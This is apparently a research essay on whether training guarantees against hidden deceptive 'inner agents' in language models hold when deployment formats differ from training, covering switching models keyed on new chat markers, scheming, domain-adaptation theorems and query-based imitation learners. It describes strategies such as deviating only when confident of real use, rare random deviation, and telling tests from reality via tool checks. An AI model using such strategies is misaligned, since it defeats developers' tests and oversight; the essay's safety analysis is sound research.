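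The case for expecting A is that B's policy is bad for the agent. B would give itself away over something as trivial as a boiled egg, very likely in one of the developers' first tests, and gain nothing by it. B also needs some way of recognising unfamiliar text, which A does not. Christiano argues that gradient descent makes part of a model intelligent only by exercising it on training data, so a clever deviation has to use machinery that already runs on that data. A new format should not activate a capable process that training never touched. It might well confuse the model, but confused output serves no goal and so does not count as deviation.

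But shared machinery shows only that the model's abilities carry over to new formats. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* warns that the objective may not carry over with them, and the agent in the maze with blue doors is a simple example. Even if one mechanism predicts text in every format, the model could use it to pursue something other than honest prediction.

Hubinger also describes a model that is honest in training only because it hasn't thought things through, and that would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. A long agent transcript provides both. Such a model would have no trigger from pretraining, because it would first form its decision rule in the new format. The strong form of the view assumes that the agent already has a settled goal and policy, which is false for this model.

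### One particular opportunity

*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that a misaligned AI doesn't need to recognise tests in order to pass them. In its example, the AI becomes confident in 1% of high-stakes situations that it is in real use. If it misbehaves only in those, it passes every test. It also gives up many chances to act, but this may be worthwhile if the remaining ones are large enough.

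One commenter under the post thought the idea of recognising deployment was misleading, and quoted the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2023 that talk of "training" and "deployment" can be confusing. A model might escape human control while developers are still training it, and after release they may go on updating it from its conversations with users. Carlsmith thinks what matters is whether the model can escape both human control and the threat that training will change its goals, and whether it can recognise reliably enough when it is able to do so.

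The commenter added the example of a model that knows a copy of o3, an OpenAI model, runs at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and infers that a copy of itself will probably run there too. If its goal is easiest to reach from inside the laboratory, it might stay honest everywhere else, including in other real deployments. Developers could put great effort into showing that the model cannot reliably tell deployment from testing, but that would not address this risk if nobody had thought to check whether it could recognise Los Alamos.

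In reply, one of the post's authors mostly agreed that a checklist of things a model must not recognise would give false confidence. The author kept the term "deployment awareness" because many people who haven't thought about scheming have heard of models spotting tests, and the commenter accepted that. The post now includes a note, credited to Bronson Schoen, warning against assuming that anyone can guess which strategies a scheming AI would use.

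The example is hypothetical, and the exchange contains no evidence that any model reasons this way. It still supports the view that format doesn't matter, since a copy at Los Alamos could use the same chat template as a copy answering questions about ferries. But it also implies that developers who accept the view cannot expect to list the triggers and test each one.

An agent could also deviate at random instead of using a trigger. The same post gives the example of an agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 interactions. It has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave hundreds of times a day in a service with millions of daily interactions. Predictive training is a far stricter filter, and the rare-input argument works well for such an agent, because it would deviate a billion times over ten trillion training inputs.

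An agent that deviates at random would have to be much more patient to survive pretraining. Hubinger calculates that if training and deployment are statistically identical, and the agent chooses the deviation rate that is best for itself, a model that gets through n training steps without deviating has a probability of m / (m + n) of deviating within m deployment steps. With ten trillion training steps and one trillion deployment steps, that is about 9%. It reaches 50% when the numbers of steps are equal. This calculation doesn't involve any new deployment format.

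### Recognising deployment from its format

The generalisation premise also helps the agent. A model that understands an unseen chat template well enough to predict honestly in it can probably work out what the template is for. Web pages discuss chatbots at length, and a system prompt followed by a user's question is plainly not an archived page. If a marker never occurred in pretraining, its presence rules out pretraining. Experiments would have to show how well real models draw such inferences, but defenders of the view can't assume that a model generalises well when it predicts and badly when it considers its own situation.

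The natural reply is that knowing it is in deployment does not give the agent a reason to act. Even if the agent in the cooking example is sure it is talking to a real user, it gains almost nothing from spoiling an egg. Acting in deployment is also risky for the agent, because companies keep logs, users complain, and developers retrain models on what they find.

How widely this reply applies depends on the numbers. In the cooking example, with G = 0.01 and C = 10, the agent stays honest as long as p is below about 0.999. If the agent believed the chance of anyone noticing was only one in 2,000, it would deviate even in this example. The reply therefore needs either a real chance of detection or an agent that gains nothing from ordinary conversations. An agent that wanted to shift its users' opinions slightly would gain something from nearly every conversation, so its deviation set could cover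 much of the new format.

A chat template also shows the agent little beyond the fact that pretraining is over, because developers use the same template in post-training and in tests. The comparison that matters for p is between tests and real use. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models a developer who hides from an AI whether a task is real, and finds that this uncertainty may lead misaligned agents to reveal themselves or may make them behave.

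The decision rule gives both results. Suppose nine out of ten apparent opportunities are tests that the agent cannot tell from real ones. Then p is at most 0.1, and the agent deviates only if G is more than nine times C. An agent with less to gain behaves, and when one with more to gain deviates, it is in a test nine times out of ten. Any feature of the format that occurred only in real use would undo both results by letting the agent tell real opportunities from tests, however familiar the rest of the input was.

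Some deployment formats supply such features. A model that can only write replies has to judge from the text whether a situation is real, while a model with tools can check. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* gives the example of writing a message to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and seeing it accepted, which would be very expensive for a tester to fake. An agent format that allows this raises p on exactly the inputs where the agent has something to gain.

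Agent formats also bring more opportunities for an inner agent to deviate. Suppose one chat in a million and one agent run in a thousand offer it a worthwhile chance. If a service moves a tenth of its traffic from chats to agent runs, the overall rate rises from one in a million to about one in ten thousand. The increase comes from the opportunities in agent runs rather than the novelty of their layout, but someone who ignored the change of format would miss it.

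Developers cannot settle the matter by watching how models behave in the new formats, because most of what they see is like the cooking question. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", because AIs have to reject catastrophically dangerous options and nobody can safely test that directly. On inputs where G is tiny, the rule predicts that a model with a patient inner agent will give the same honest output as a model without one, so a million good answers about eggs would barely help developers tell the two apart.

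## The view that large shifts make the bound unverifiable

Because developers can learn so little from ordinary conversations, they have to rely on training to have removed any inner agent. Critics of the rare-input argument answer that training can remove only the deviations that occur during it, so if the inputs change enough afterwards, nobody can check what the model will do with them.

### Two models with the same training loss

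Suppose developers add a marker to their chat template after pretraining, so no pretraining text contains it. A model that predicts honestly on every input can be turned into a switching model by adding one test for the marker. The switching model outputs the honest prediction unless the marker is present, in which case it outputs whatever serves the agent's goal.

The two models give identical probabilities on all pretraining text. If the marker came before the kettle sentence, the switching model could swap the probabilities of "boil" and "whistle", which would add 0.21 nats of loss. But no training text contains the marker, so the training loss never includes this added loss.

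Their losses also match on held-out text from the same sources, as do their scores on any benchmark in the old formats. Gradient descent cannot separate them either, because the parameters that produce the deviant outputs affect no training prediction and so have zero gradient. (Many developers also shrink all parameters slightly at each step, which would slowly erode machinery that does nothing in training, but not machinery that honest prediction also uses.) The deviation set has probability zero under the training distribution, the best value the rare-input bound could give. But if every conversation in deployment opens with the marker, the deviation set contains every deployment input.

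One conversation in the new template would expose a switching model this crude. A subtler one could switch only when the marker appears together with some condition that the developers' tests never include. Training on the template doesn't solve the problem, because this year's data won't include next year's tool or agent layout. Anyone who expects honesty in a format that training never covered is therefore assuming that training tends to produce the honest model rather than the switching one.

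Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes the worry in similar terms. A rich space of possible models contains some malign ones with very good scores, and training selects for very good scores. Demski knows of no argument that rules this out. Someone he spoke with thought the problem applied only to systems rewarded for reaching goals, not to networks that merely predict, such as GPT. Demski replies that nobody has the tools to say when inner agents can arise, so nobody can exempt predictors.

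### Honest prediction where there are no data

In a comment under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth claimed that "an objective isn't even well-defined without a distribution". His example is a classifier trained on labelled images. Swapping "true" and "false" in the objective would ruin the classifier in the same way as swapping them in the data. Wentworth concludes that there is no line between a bad objective and bad training data.

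Log loss illustrates the claim well. The honest prediction for a token is the share of the time that it follows a given input:

P(token | input) = P(input followed by token) / P(input)

If an input has probability zero in training, the conditional probability of any continuation is zero divided by zero, so someone has to decide what honest prediction means there. For an input with a new chat marker, it could mean predicting what a web page that used the marker would probably contain, or what a helpful assistant would write. These differ, since a web page that reproduces a chat may continue it with a joke at the user's expense.

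Demski was not persuaded that problems should be divided up as Wentworth proposed. He distinguished optimization in which every candidate can be scored from optimization under uncertainty, in which some of the information needed for scoring is missing. Training a network on a sample of text is optimization under uncertainty. The training algorithm fills in the missing information through its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some models over others that fit the data equally well. Demski thought this was where inner agents arise. He later accepted Wentworth's suggestion that what an objective refers to might be separable from the uncertainty about it.

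The two mostly argued about whether to call this a fault in the objective or in the search. Either way, a low training loss does not determine how the model behaves in the new template.

### Impossibility theorems for learning under shift

Most guarantees in learning theory assume that training and test examples come from one fixed distribution, as Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. Domain adaptation is the study of what remains possible when the two distributions differ. The learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one.

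Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this work:

- Similar inputs: the two distributions of unlabelled examples are close to each other.
- A common classifier: some classifier available to the learner has low error on both distributions.
- Covariate shift: the correct label for any given example is the same under both distributions.

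They proved that, under covariate shift, neither a common classifier nor similar inputs is enough on its own. This holds for every algorithm that has no labelled examples from the new distribution.

A simple example shows why similar inputs matter. Suppose a ferry company trains a program to sort emails into complaints and other messages, then uses it on chat messages, which look nothing like emails. Chat messages that end in "thanks" are all sarcastic complaints in one possible world and all sincere in another. The labelled emails and unlabelled chat messages are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm produces the same program. If that program sorts 70% of the "thanks" messages correctly in one world, it sorts 30% correctly in the other. This happens because the training emails are too different from the chat messages, even though each world has a classifier that is always right and each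 message has a fixed label.

The choice between the honest and switching models has the same structure. Some predictor works in both formats, but the new inputs don't resemble the old ones.

Developers cannot in general rely on giving more weight to the training text that looks most like deployment, such as forum questions, to compensate for a large shift. Ben David and colleagues show that reweighting can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks cannot be told apart using the training data.

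There are also positive results, such as the standard bound in Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024). It limits the error on the new distribution to the sum of four terms: the lowest training error available, a term that shrinks as the sample grows, the average disagreement between the two sets of labels, and the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. If 1% of deployment inputs are in a wholly new format and the rest are distributed as in training, the distance is 0.01 and the bound is useful. If every deployment input is in the new format, the distance is 1, so the bound permits an error rate of 100%.

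More data from the new format would help, but possibly not enough. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and text has an enormous number of possible inputs. They also prove that unlabelled examples from the new distribution are useful, which is somewhat encouraging because developers have plenty of transcripts but few verified answers.

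### What past behaviour reveals about an agent

These theorems hold for any learner. An observer who assumes the model is a competent agent with a goal might expect to predict it better. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much this assumption improves prediction.

They assume that the AI has an internal model of the world and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the AI is grounded, meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment. In training, observers see each decision's outcome, including its utility on a scale from 0 to 1. After a shift, the observers ask whether they can rule out even one decision as inferior under every internal model that fits what they saw.

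Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients at a new clinic also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two internal models fit the training data exactly but make different predictions for these patients. The table gives the success rates that follow from the paper's equations.

| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
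|---|---|---|
| Training patients, under both internal models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second internal model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B at the new clinic, and one with the second would choose A. An observer could not determine from the training records which model the AI has.

The disagreement is possible because only two in five training patients had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. The training data doesn't show how the other three in five would respond at that value, so the AI's predictions for them could be anything. Its estimate of B's advantage over A could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, a range whose width, 1.2, is twice the unseen share of patients. The range would be only 0.1 wide if 95% of training patients had had that blood pressure, and would run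 from −1 to 1 if none had. A format's share of the training data limits the AI's estimates in much the same way.

So far the observers know what the shift does. Bellot and colleagues then prove that if the AI learns only that certain variables behave differently, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision in any situation. Suppose the medical AI learns only that blood pressure works differently at another hospital. Every patient there might have the blood pressure they would not have had in training. Then every outcome is unseen, and the AI could believe that A always works and B never does.

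A deployed language model usually has more information than that, because it can read the new template. Bellot and colleagues show that giving the AI data about its new situation narrows the range. If the AI moves to an older population and knows that 90% of patients there have high blood pressure, rather than 40%, its estimate of B's advantage can be no lower than −0.55. That still doesn't rule out either treatment. Observing an AI that is grounded in several environments tightens the predictions further, which is a reason to train and study models in many formats.

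All of this assumes that observers know the AI's goal, and with an inner agent they do not. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI has its own idea of a good outcome, with no known relation to the measured one, its choices after a shift are unconstrained. If the AI agrees that the outcome is good at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, its choices are partly constrained, and the lower limit on B's advantage is −0.64. A patient inner agent need not satisfy even that condition, since it predicts well to survive training, whatever it thinks of the result.

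The theorems apply better to an inner agent than to a plain predictor, which makes no decisions in pretraining and has no evident utility. They also allow any internal model that fits the data, however strange, but give no probability that an AI would have a strange one.

### Which model training finds

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize the step from possible to likely in an argument by Joe Carlsmith about schemers, models that behave well in training to protect their own goals. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. Since there are "more" possible schemers, we should expect training to produce one unless there is some reason it wouldn't.

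Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of functions that fit all 992 problems has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of those functions give wrong answers to other sums, yet trained networks learn to add.

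They also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who built something close to the honest and switching models by adding a term to the loss that rewarded failure on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks had almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples, even though the bad networks lay close to the good one in parameter space.

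This is good evidence that gradient descent does not choose at random among models with the same training loss. But it comes from new examples of the same task, so it is weaker evidence about a new format. Belrose and Pope cite other work by John Miller and colleagues, which found that training performance predicts test performance well even on fairly different test sets. That is closer to the case of a new format, though a prediction that usually holds can still fail on a few chosen inputs.

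Carlsmith replied that he had not assumed a random choice. If Bob eats out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, it is worth considering that he went to a Chinese one, even if we know he didn't pick at random. This seems fair, but it only supports taking the possibility of scheming seriously. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

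Another commenter objected to counting functions and proposed counting programs instead, with more weight on short ones. By that measure, if the switching model needs 20 more bits than the honest one, it gets about a millionth of the weight. But there may be a million different goals that the switching model could have, and together those versions would match the honest model's weight. Demski suspects that a short piece of added code could turn any model into a treacherous one, and says that nobody knows how to prove otherwise. It is also unknown how closely gradient descent follows any such weighting.

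Models that write out their reasoning before they answer provide some direct evidence. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports that this reasoning contains no traces of scheming in regular training environments, even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training put no pressure on the written reasoning to look harmless. This is evidence against an agent that plots throughout training, but only weak evidence against a switching model, which has nothing to plot until the marker appears.

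Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay also disagreed about how much deployment differs from training. Belrose and Pope write that training has to produce systems that behave well in all the scenarios they are likely to encounter. One critic objected that training covers only the scenarios likely in the training distribution, and that anyone who thinks the difference is unimportant should say so. A defender argued that the shift is mild, that developers keep training models after release, and that the difference matters only to someone who already believes the model is scheming.

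The critic replied that a program trained to recognise tanks from daytime photographs of tanks and night-time photographs without them may become a daylight detector, which will fail in real use without any scheming. This refutes the claim that only people who believe in scheming need to worry about shift. But a daylight detector has no goal of its own, so the example shows only that behaviour after a shift can be badly mistaken, not that an inner agent is likely.

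When someone asked for specific shifts that would not be mild, the critic described future AIs that know a great deal about their own training and do research with little supervision in large data centres. Discoveries by other copies and outside political events could change what such an AI believes about its situation. A real chance to seize power would also be a shift, since training would have included no such chance.

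### Inputs that the agent creates

An agent's own actions add to this shift, because each action affects what the agent reads next. Suppose an agent is rebooking passengers after a ferry is cancelled. It writes a script, the script produces a file with an error, and the agent leaves itself a note about the error to read the next morning. Each item is a little unlike web text and depends on the ones before it. After a few hundred steps, the agent is reading a history that no document contains.

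Small differences therefore multiply. Suppose each step in a transcript is at most 1.05 times as probable in deployment as it would have been in training. Over 200 steps, the whole transcript can be 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times as probable. If deviations are capped at one in five million training inputs, as in the earlier example, the ratio rule caps them at about one in 300 in deployment. By 400 steps the cap exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains anything.

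These figures assume the worst possible drift. An honest model would have no reason to drift towards the deviation set, but an inner agent might. Several next actions are often about equally plausible, and an agent could choose among them based on where they lead without making any bad predictions.

Continued training can catch up with some of this shift. If new inputs replace 1% of a service's remaining familiar inputs each day, about 26% of its traffic is unfamiliar just before each monthly retraining, or about 7% if retraining is weekly. Retraining on a deviation can only happen after the deviation, so it protects against repeated small harms much better than against a single large one.

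Some systems may not have separate updates. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers continual learning, in which a model changes its behaviour as it works. Today an evaluation describes a fixed version of the model and stays valid until the next update. A model that learns in use drifts from the version the evaluators tested. Its inputs and parameters change together, and a change in either can cause further change in the other.

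### Familiar features in unfamiliar formats

A bound that nobody can verify for a new format may still hold there, because even an agent with bad goals might never act on them. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* argues that a model that schemes in training may keep acting aligned for its whole deployment. A model needs only some general beliefs about being an AI in training, which need not be very accurate, to behave well there for its own reasons, but it may need a much better grasp of its situation to act against its developers.

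Defenders of the bound also reply that new formats consist mostly of familiar language. Even if the exact string that opens a chat has never occurred before, a network doesn't look up strings but predicts from features of its input, such as the language, the topic and whether somebody has asked a question. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, consider a good choice of features crucial for adapting a classifier to a new kind of data.

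Overlap in features can make the ratio rule useful again. If the model's behaviour depends on the input only through certain features, and no combination of their values is more than M times as common in deployment as in training, then the deviation set is also at most M times as common, even if none of the exact deployment inputs appeared in training. Suppose that inputs the model's features represent as timetable questions make up one in 1,000 training inputs and one in 20 deployment inputs, and that no other combination grows by a larger factor. Then M is 50, whereas it would be infinite if the rule compared exact strings, and the cap rises from one in five million to one in 100,000.

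Combinations of features matter as well as the separate features. With 50 independent yes-or-no features, each true of half the training inputs, every feature is familiar, but any particular combination has a probability of about one in a quadrillion. A training run of ten trillion inputs has less than a 1% chance of containing it.

The harder condition to establish is that the model depends on the input only through those features. Researchers can choose a list of features, such as topic, grammar and tone, and measure the overlap in them precisely, but they must also show that the model uses nothing else. The switching model fails this condition because it uses all of the honest model's features and also tests for the marker.

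Researchers could instead take the features from the model's own internal activity. But the marker test has the same value throughout pretraining text, so a list compiled from that text would probably omit it. Running the model on chats in the new template would reveal the test, but finding it would show little, because an honest model also has to detect the marker to predict well after it. Researchers would need to trace what the model does with the feature on the inputs they have, then argue that it does nothing different on other inputs.

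A capable inner agent would weaken the evidence further, because it would produce part of the internal activity being checked. It is unknown whether gradient descent would ever produce an agent that disguised its features, but a check that assumed it could not would be assuming much of what it was meant to prove. A high average overlap between the features' distributions in training and in use would not be reassuring either. If 999 of a model's 1,000 features had exactly the same distribution in both, the average overlap would be at least 99.9%, but the remaining feature could be the one that makes the switching model deviate on every input.

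## Guarantees that do not rest on a fixed input distribution

Comparing features and comparing exact strings both measure how far deployment inputs have moved from training inputs. Two proposals try to guarantee safety without measuring this. One uses a learner that keeps learning after release and consults a person when plausible explanations disagree. The other bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

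### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner to imitate a particular person, the demonstrator. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the environment resets, as if a self-driving car came back undamaged after every crash. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails clients and cannot restart a relationship that has gone wrong. Their learner never stops training, and the situations it meets can change in any way.

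The learner keeps a list of hypotheses, each a rule that gives the probabilities of the demonstrator's next action after any history. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learner chooses its own actions in three steps.

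1. It keeps a hypothesis for consideration if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all heavier ones, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
3. If the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the missing probability, the learner hands the decision to the demonstrator.

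In the earlier kettle sentence, the demonstrator's probabilities for "boil", "whistle" and "sing" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The learner gives equal weight to an honest hypothesis and a switching hypothesis, which swaps the probabilities of "boil" and "whistle" after a new chat marker. On ordinary text the two hypotheses agree, so the lower of their probabilities for each word add up to 1 and the learner never asks. After the marker, the lower probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7, so the learner asks 30% of the time. Each answer moves the weights towards the honest hypothesis by 0.21 nats on average. With α = 0.001, the learner stops considering the switching hypothesis after about 33 answers, or roughly 110 sentences.

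The switching hypothesis can do little harm in the meantime. The sentence continues with "whistle" with probability 0.39, of which 0.3 comes from the learner's own choice and 0.09 from the demonstrator's. As long as the learner still considers the true hypothesis, its own probability for an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's, because it uses the lowest probability among the hypotheses it considers. If q is the probability of asking the demonstrator, each action is therefore at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. These factors multiply over a run. If the values of q add up to 5, the product is at most e^5, or about 148, so an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator has a chance of at most about one in seven million.

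This calculation does not depend on how common an input was in training. A hypothesis that departs from the true one only when the factors of RSA-2048 appear in the input would keep its weight for years, since it predicts perfectly until then. When the factors appear, the two hypotheses disagree and the learner makes a query, so nobody has to produce the factors in advance.

### What Cohen and colleagues prove

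The learner would be trivially safe if it always asked, so Cohen and colleagues first show that asking becomes rare. Let A be the number of possible actions and w the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Then

expected sum over all steps of q³ ≤ (A / α³) × (24/w + 12)

If the cubes of q have a finite sum, the frequency of questions must fall towards zero, but the total number can still grow without limit. For example, if q were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the learner would have asked about 2,000 questions by step one million.

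They also prove that the learner considers the true hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 90% for w = 0.01 and α = 0.001. A smaller α raises this probability but also steeply raises the limit on questions, which depends on the cube of α.

Their main result covers any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout. Let p be the event's probability in that case, t the number of steps and s the right-hand side of the inequality above, and let u = t²s / 27p. The probability that the event happens under the learner, while the true hypothesis remains under consideration, is at most

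t²s / (log u − 3 log log(1 + u^(1/3)))³

This bound tends to zero as p does, so events that the demonstrator would never cause do not happen unless the learner drops the true hypothesis. For events that are merely very unlikely, the bound is extremely weak. With two actions, the values of w and α above and 1,000 steps, it falls below 1 only when p is less than about 10^−730,000. The simpler calculation with 1 + q gives a much tighter bound when the learner rarely asks, but it cannot be used in the theorem because limiting the sum of the cubes of q does not limit the sum of q. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

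In Cohen and colleagues' one simulation, the learner did much better than the theorem requires. The demonstrator was a travel agent who chose the features of restaurants for three clients, each of whom would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The learner started with 531,441 hypotheses about how she chose. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked her for 487 on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theorem's limit for the α they used, 10^−14, is about 2 × 10^50. The gap suggests that the proof is loose, at least for simple problems, but here the learner's hypotheses included the true one by construction.

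At step 1,000 of one run, the hypotheses under consideration assigned a certain recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The hypothesis with nearly all the weight assigned it 0.22. The learner used the lowest probability, 0.11, and assigned the difference to asking.

### The assumption that the truth is on the list

The proofs require realizability, meaning that the true rule is on the list with a positive prior weight. Designers can arrange this by listing every program that runs within some time limit and halving the prior weight for each extra bit of length. The list then includes the demonstrator if any such program describes her. Designers must still set α well below the true rule's weight, which they don't know, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. Cohen and colleagues also concede that a real person will always differ somewhat from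 any computational model of her. They think a close approximation on the list would plausibly be enough, but leave the proof to others.

A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, showed what can go wrong if α is too large. In the commenter's example, there are ten billion equally weighted hypotheses, and all but the true one describe agents that behave perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, then kill her. With α = 0.0001, the learner considers only 10,000 hypotheses at a time, so it has about one chance in a million of including the true one. If it leaves out the true one, the hypotheses it considers all agree, and it acts without asking the demonstrator. With α = 10^−11, it considers all ten billion, and it asks because the true hypothesis predicts a different action. Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, agreed that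 the learner needs a small enough α.

The commenter then extended the first case. If the demonstrator has died, the learner's questions go unanswered. The learner records the lack of response as her behaviour and eventually imitates her very accurately by doing nothing.

### How many questions the learner needs

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano constructed a case in which the learner must ask on every decision. There are 1,000 decisions and 1,000 hypotheses, 999 of them bad. On one unknown decision, all 999 bad hypotheses predict that the same catastrophic action is right, and only the true one predicts the catastrophe. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis falsely predicts that the right action would be catastrophic. The learner faces a 999-to-1 split every time, so it always has to ask. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano guessed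 that w is below 2^(−10^14) for a realistic demonstrator.

Cohen accepted the conclusion but thought the case was unrealistic for early learning. Most wrong hypotheses would fail to predict an ordinary paragraph, so each early answer would eliminate at least half of the heavier ones. Once only capable hypotheses remain, some honest and some that would make a deliberate error at a chosen moment, the number of questions should depend on the ratio of the two groups' weights.

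Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that makes this precise for the simplest case, with two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that each predict one action with certainty. She assumed that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and that the malign hypotheses, which would cause harm on purpose, weigh at most ε in total. The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis lighter than δ. At each step it compares the weights behind the two actions, and takes the leading action if the lead is more than ε or the other action has no weight. Otherwise it asks. A lead of more than ε is safe to act on because the malign hypotheses don't weigh enough to have created it.

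With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the learner at first asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. After about seven answers, the remaining weight is about 0.01. From then on, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight at least 0.0001, so the learner asks at most about 100 more questions. In general, the total is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

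Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for people who behave deterministically. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, malign hypotheses can shift the probabilities slightly instead of making outright errors. In that case, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of ε/δ, here 10,000.

His larger worry was that ε/δ itself could well be 2^100 or more, about 1.3 × 10^30. Asking that many questions at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. If the intended hypothesis is a program of a trillion bits, a malign program needs to be only 0.00000001% shorter to have 100 bits to spare. Filling those bits arbitrarily gives about 2^100 malign programs that are no longer than the intended one.

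Cohen guessed that malign programs would be longer, because they have to predict what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to betray her. The part that only predicts her should be a shorter program by itself. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole, since a program that generates a description of a person and then runs it can be much shorter than the description. Whether the method is practical depends on who is right, and neither claimed to have settled the question.

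Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when malign hypotheses would act. Cohen expected many of them to pick the same few excellent moments, so that one answer would expose them all. Christiano thought competent ones would avoid crowded moments. If there were two billion of them and people would answer only a billion questions, at least one of the two billion best moments would have at most a 50% chance of prompting a question.

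### What a new format costs

Kosoy's limit on questions covers the learner's whole lifetime and holds for any sequence of inputs. If developers introduce five new agent formats, the questions they prompt all count toward the same total of about 107. The rare-input bound, by contrast, places no limit on deviations in a format that had zero probability in training. The imitator responds to such a format by asking more questions, so it stays safe.

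An agent may need to ask for help at bad times. For example, one that rebooks ferry passengers might meet an unfamiliar error at three in the morning and have to wait for someone who can read hundreds of steps of the transcript and know what to do. Kosoy's rule assumes that asking is always safe, an assumption she said people should question. Christiano asked whether many well-behaved systems might all stop to ask at the same moment. They probably would if a new format reached all of them on the same day.

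Cohen and colleagues also assume that anyone affected by an action responds the same way regardless of who or what chose it. A user who treats a message differently because a program wrote it violates this assumption. Their theorems do not cover a malign hypothesis that causes harm through the physical effects of the computer running it, a gap that Kosoy pointed out.

### Why a single neural network does not supply the hypotheses

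The method works because the honest hypothesis stays on the list, where its predictions can differ from those of the other hypotheses. Gradient descent produces one set of parameters. If it produces the switching model, nothing else in the system represents the honest model, and nothing triggers a question when the marker appears. The network's next-token probabilities can't replace the list, because a switching model can give a deviant token 99% without any internal disagreement.

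Hubinger thought of gradient descent as roughly choosing the single highest-weighted hypothesis under a preference for simple ones. His main reservation in the discussion was that he found it hard to see how to extract the next several thousand. A search that moves from one set of parameters to a nearby one finds whichever good model is easiest to reach. Christiano added that efficient systems will probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so considering them all could multiply the computation needed for every output by ε/δ.

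Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, or adding noise to the training, and asking for guidance when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator defers to the demonstrator when an ensemble of models disagrees enough. The imitator proved more robust, though the experiment used environments that reset. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and that the similarity probably grows with size. If each of ten networks has an independent 10% chance of being a switching model, the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. If the networks always turn out alike, it is still 10%. Cohen said that he claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

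Kosoy also proposed training a single network to know when to abstain and ask. The network would practise on a huge variety of artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity-weighted distribution, scoring zero for asking and losing points for confident errors. Hubinger objected that a model would recognise the real world, for instance from the date on a web page. Kosoy replied that if the real world is a draw from the practice distribution, as realizability implies, there is no difference to recognise. They agreed that the difficulty lies in the realizability assumption, which Hubinger doubted was practical. For a single network, then, the argument still depends on whether deployment resembles training.

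### Counting dangerous predictors instead of dangerous inputs

Bengio and colleagues accept that training will produce one network and ask how likely that network is to be dangerous. In their design, Scientist AI, the predictor's target is the posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. A guardrail, written in ordinary code around the predictor, uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

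A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, rather than never answering, would raise the log-odds of the harm over the whole deployment by more than a chosen threshold. If the harm has a one-in-10,000 chance when the system never answers, then with a threshold of 0.7 nats, a predictor is dangerous if using it would raise that chance above about two in 10,000.

Two quantities enter their bound, both defined within loss bands, the groups of predictors with nearly equal training loss:

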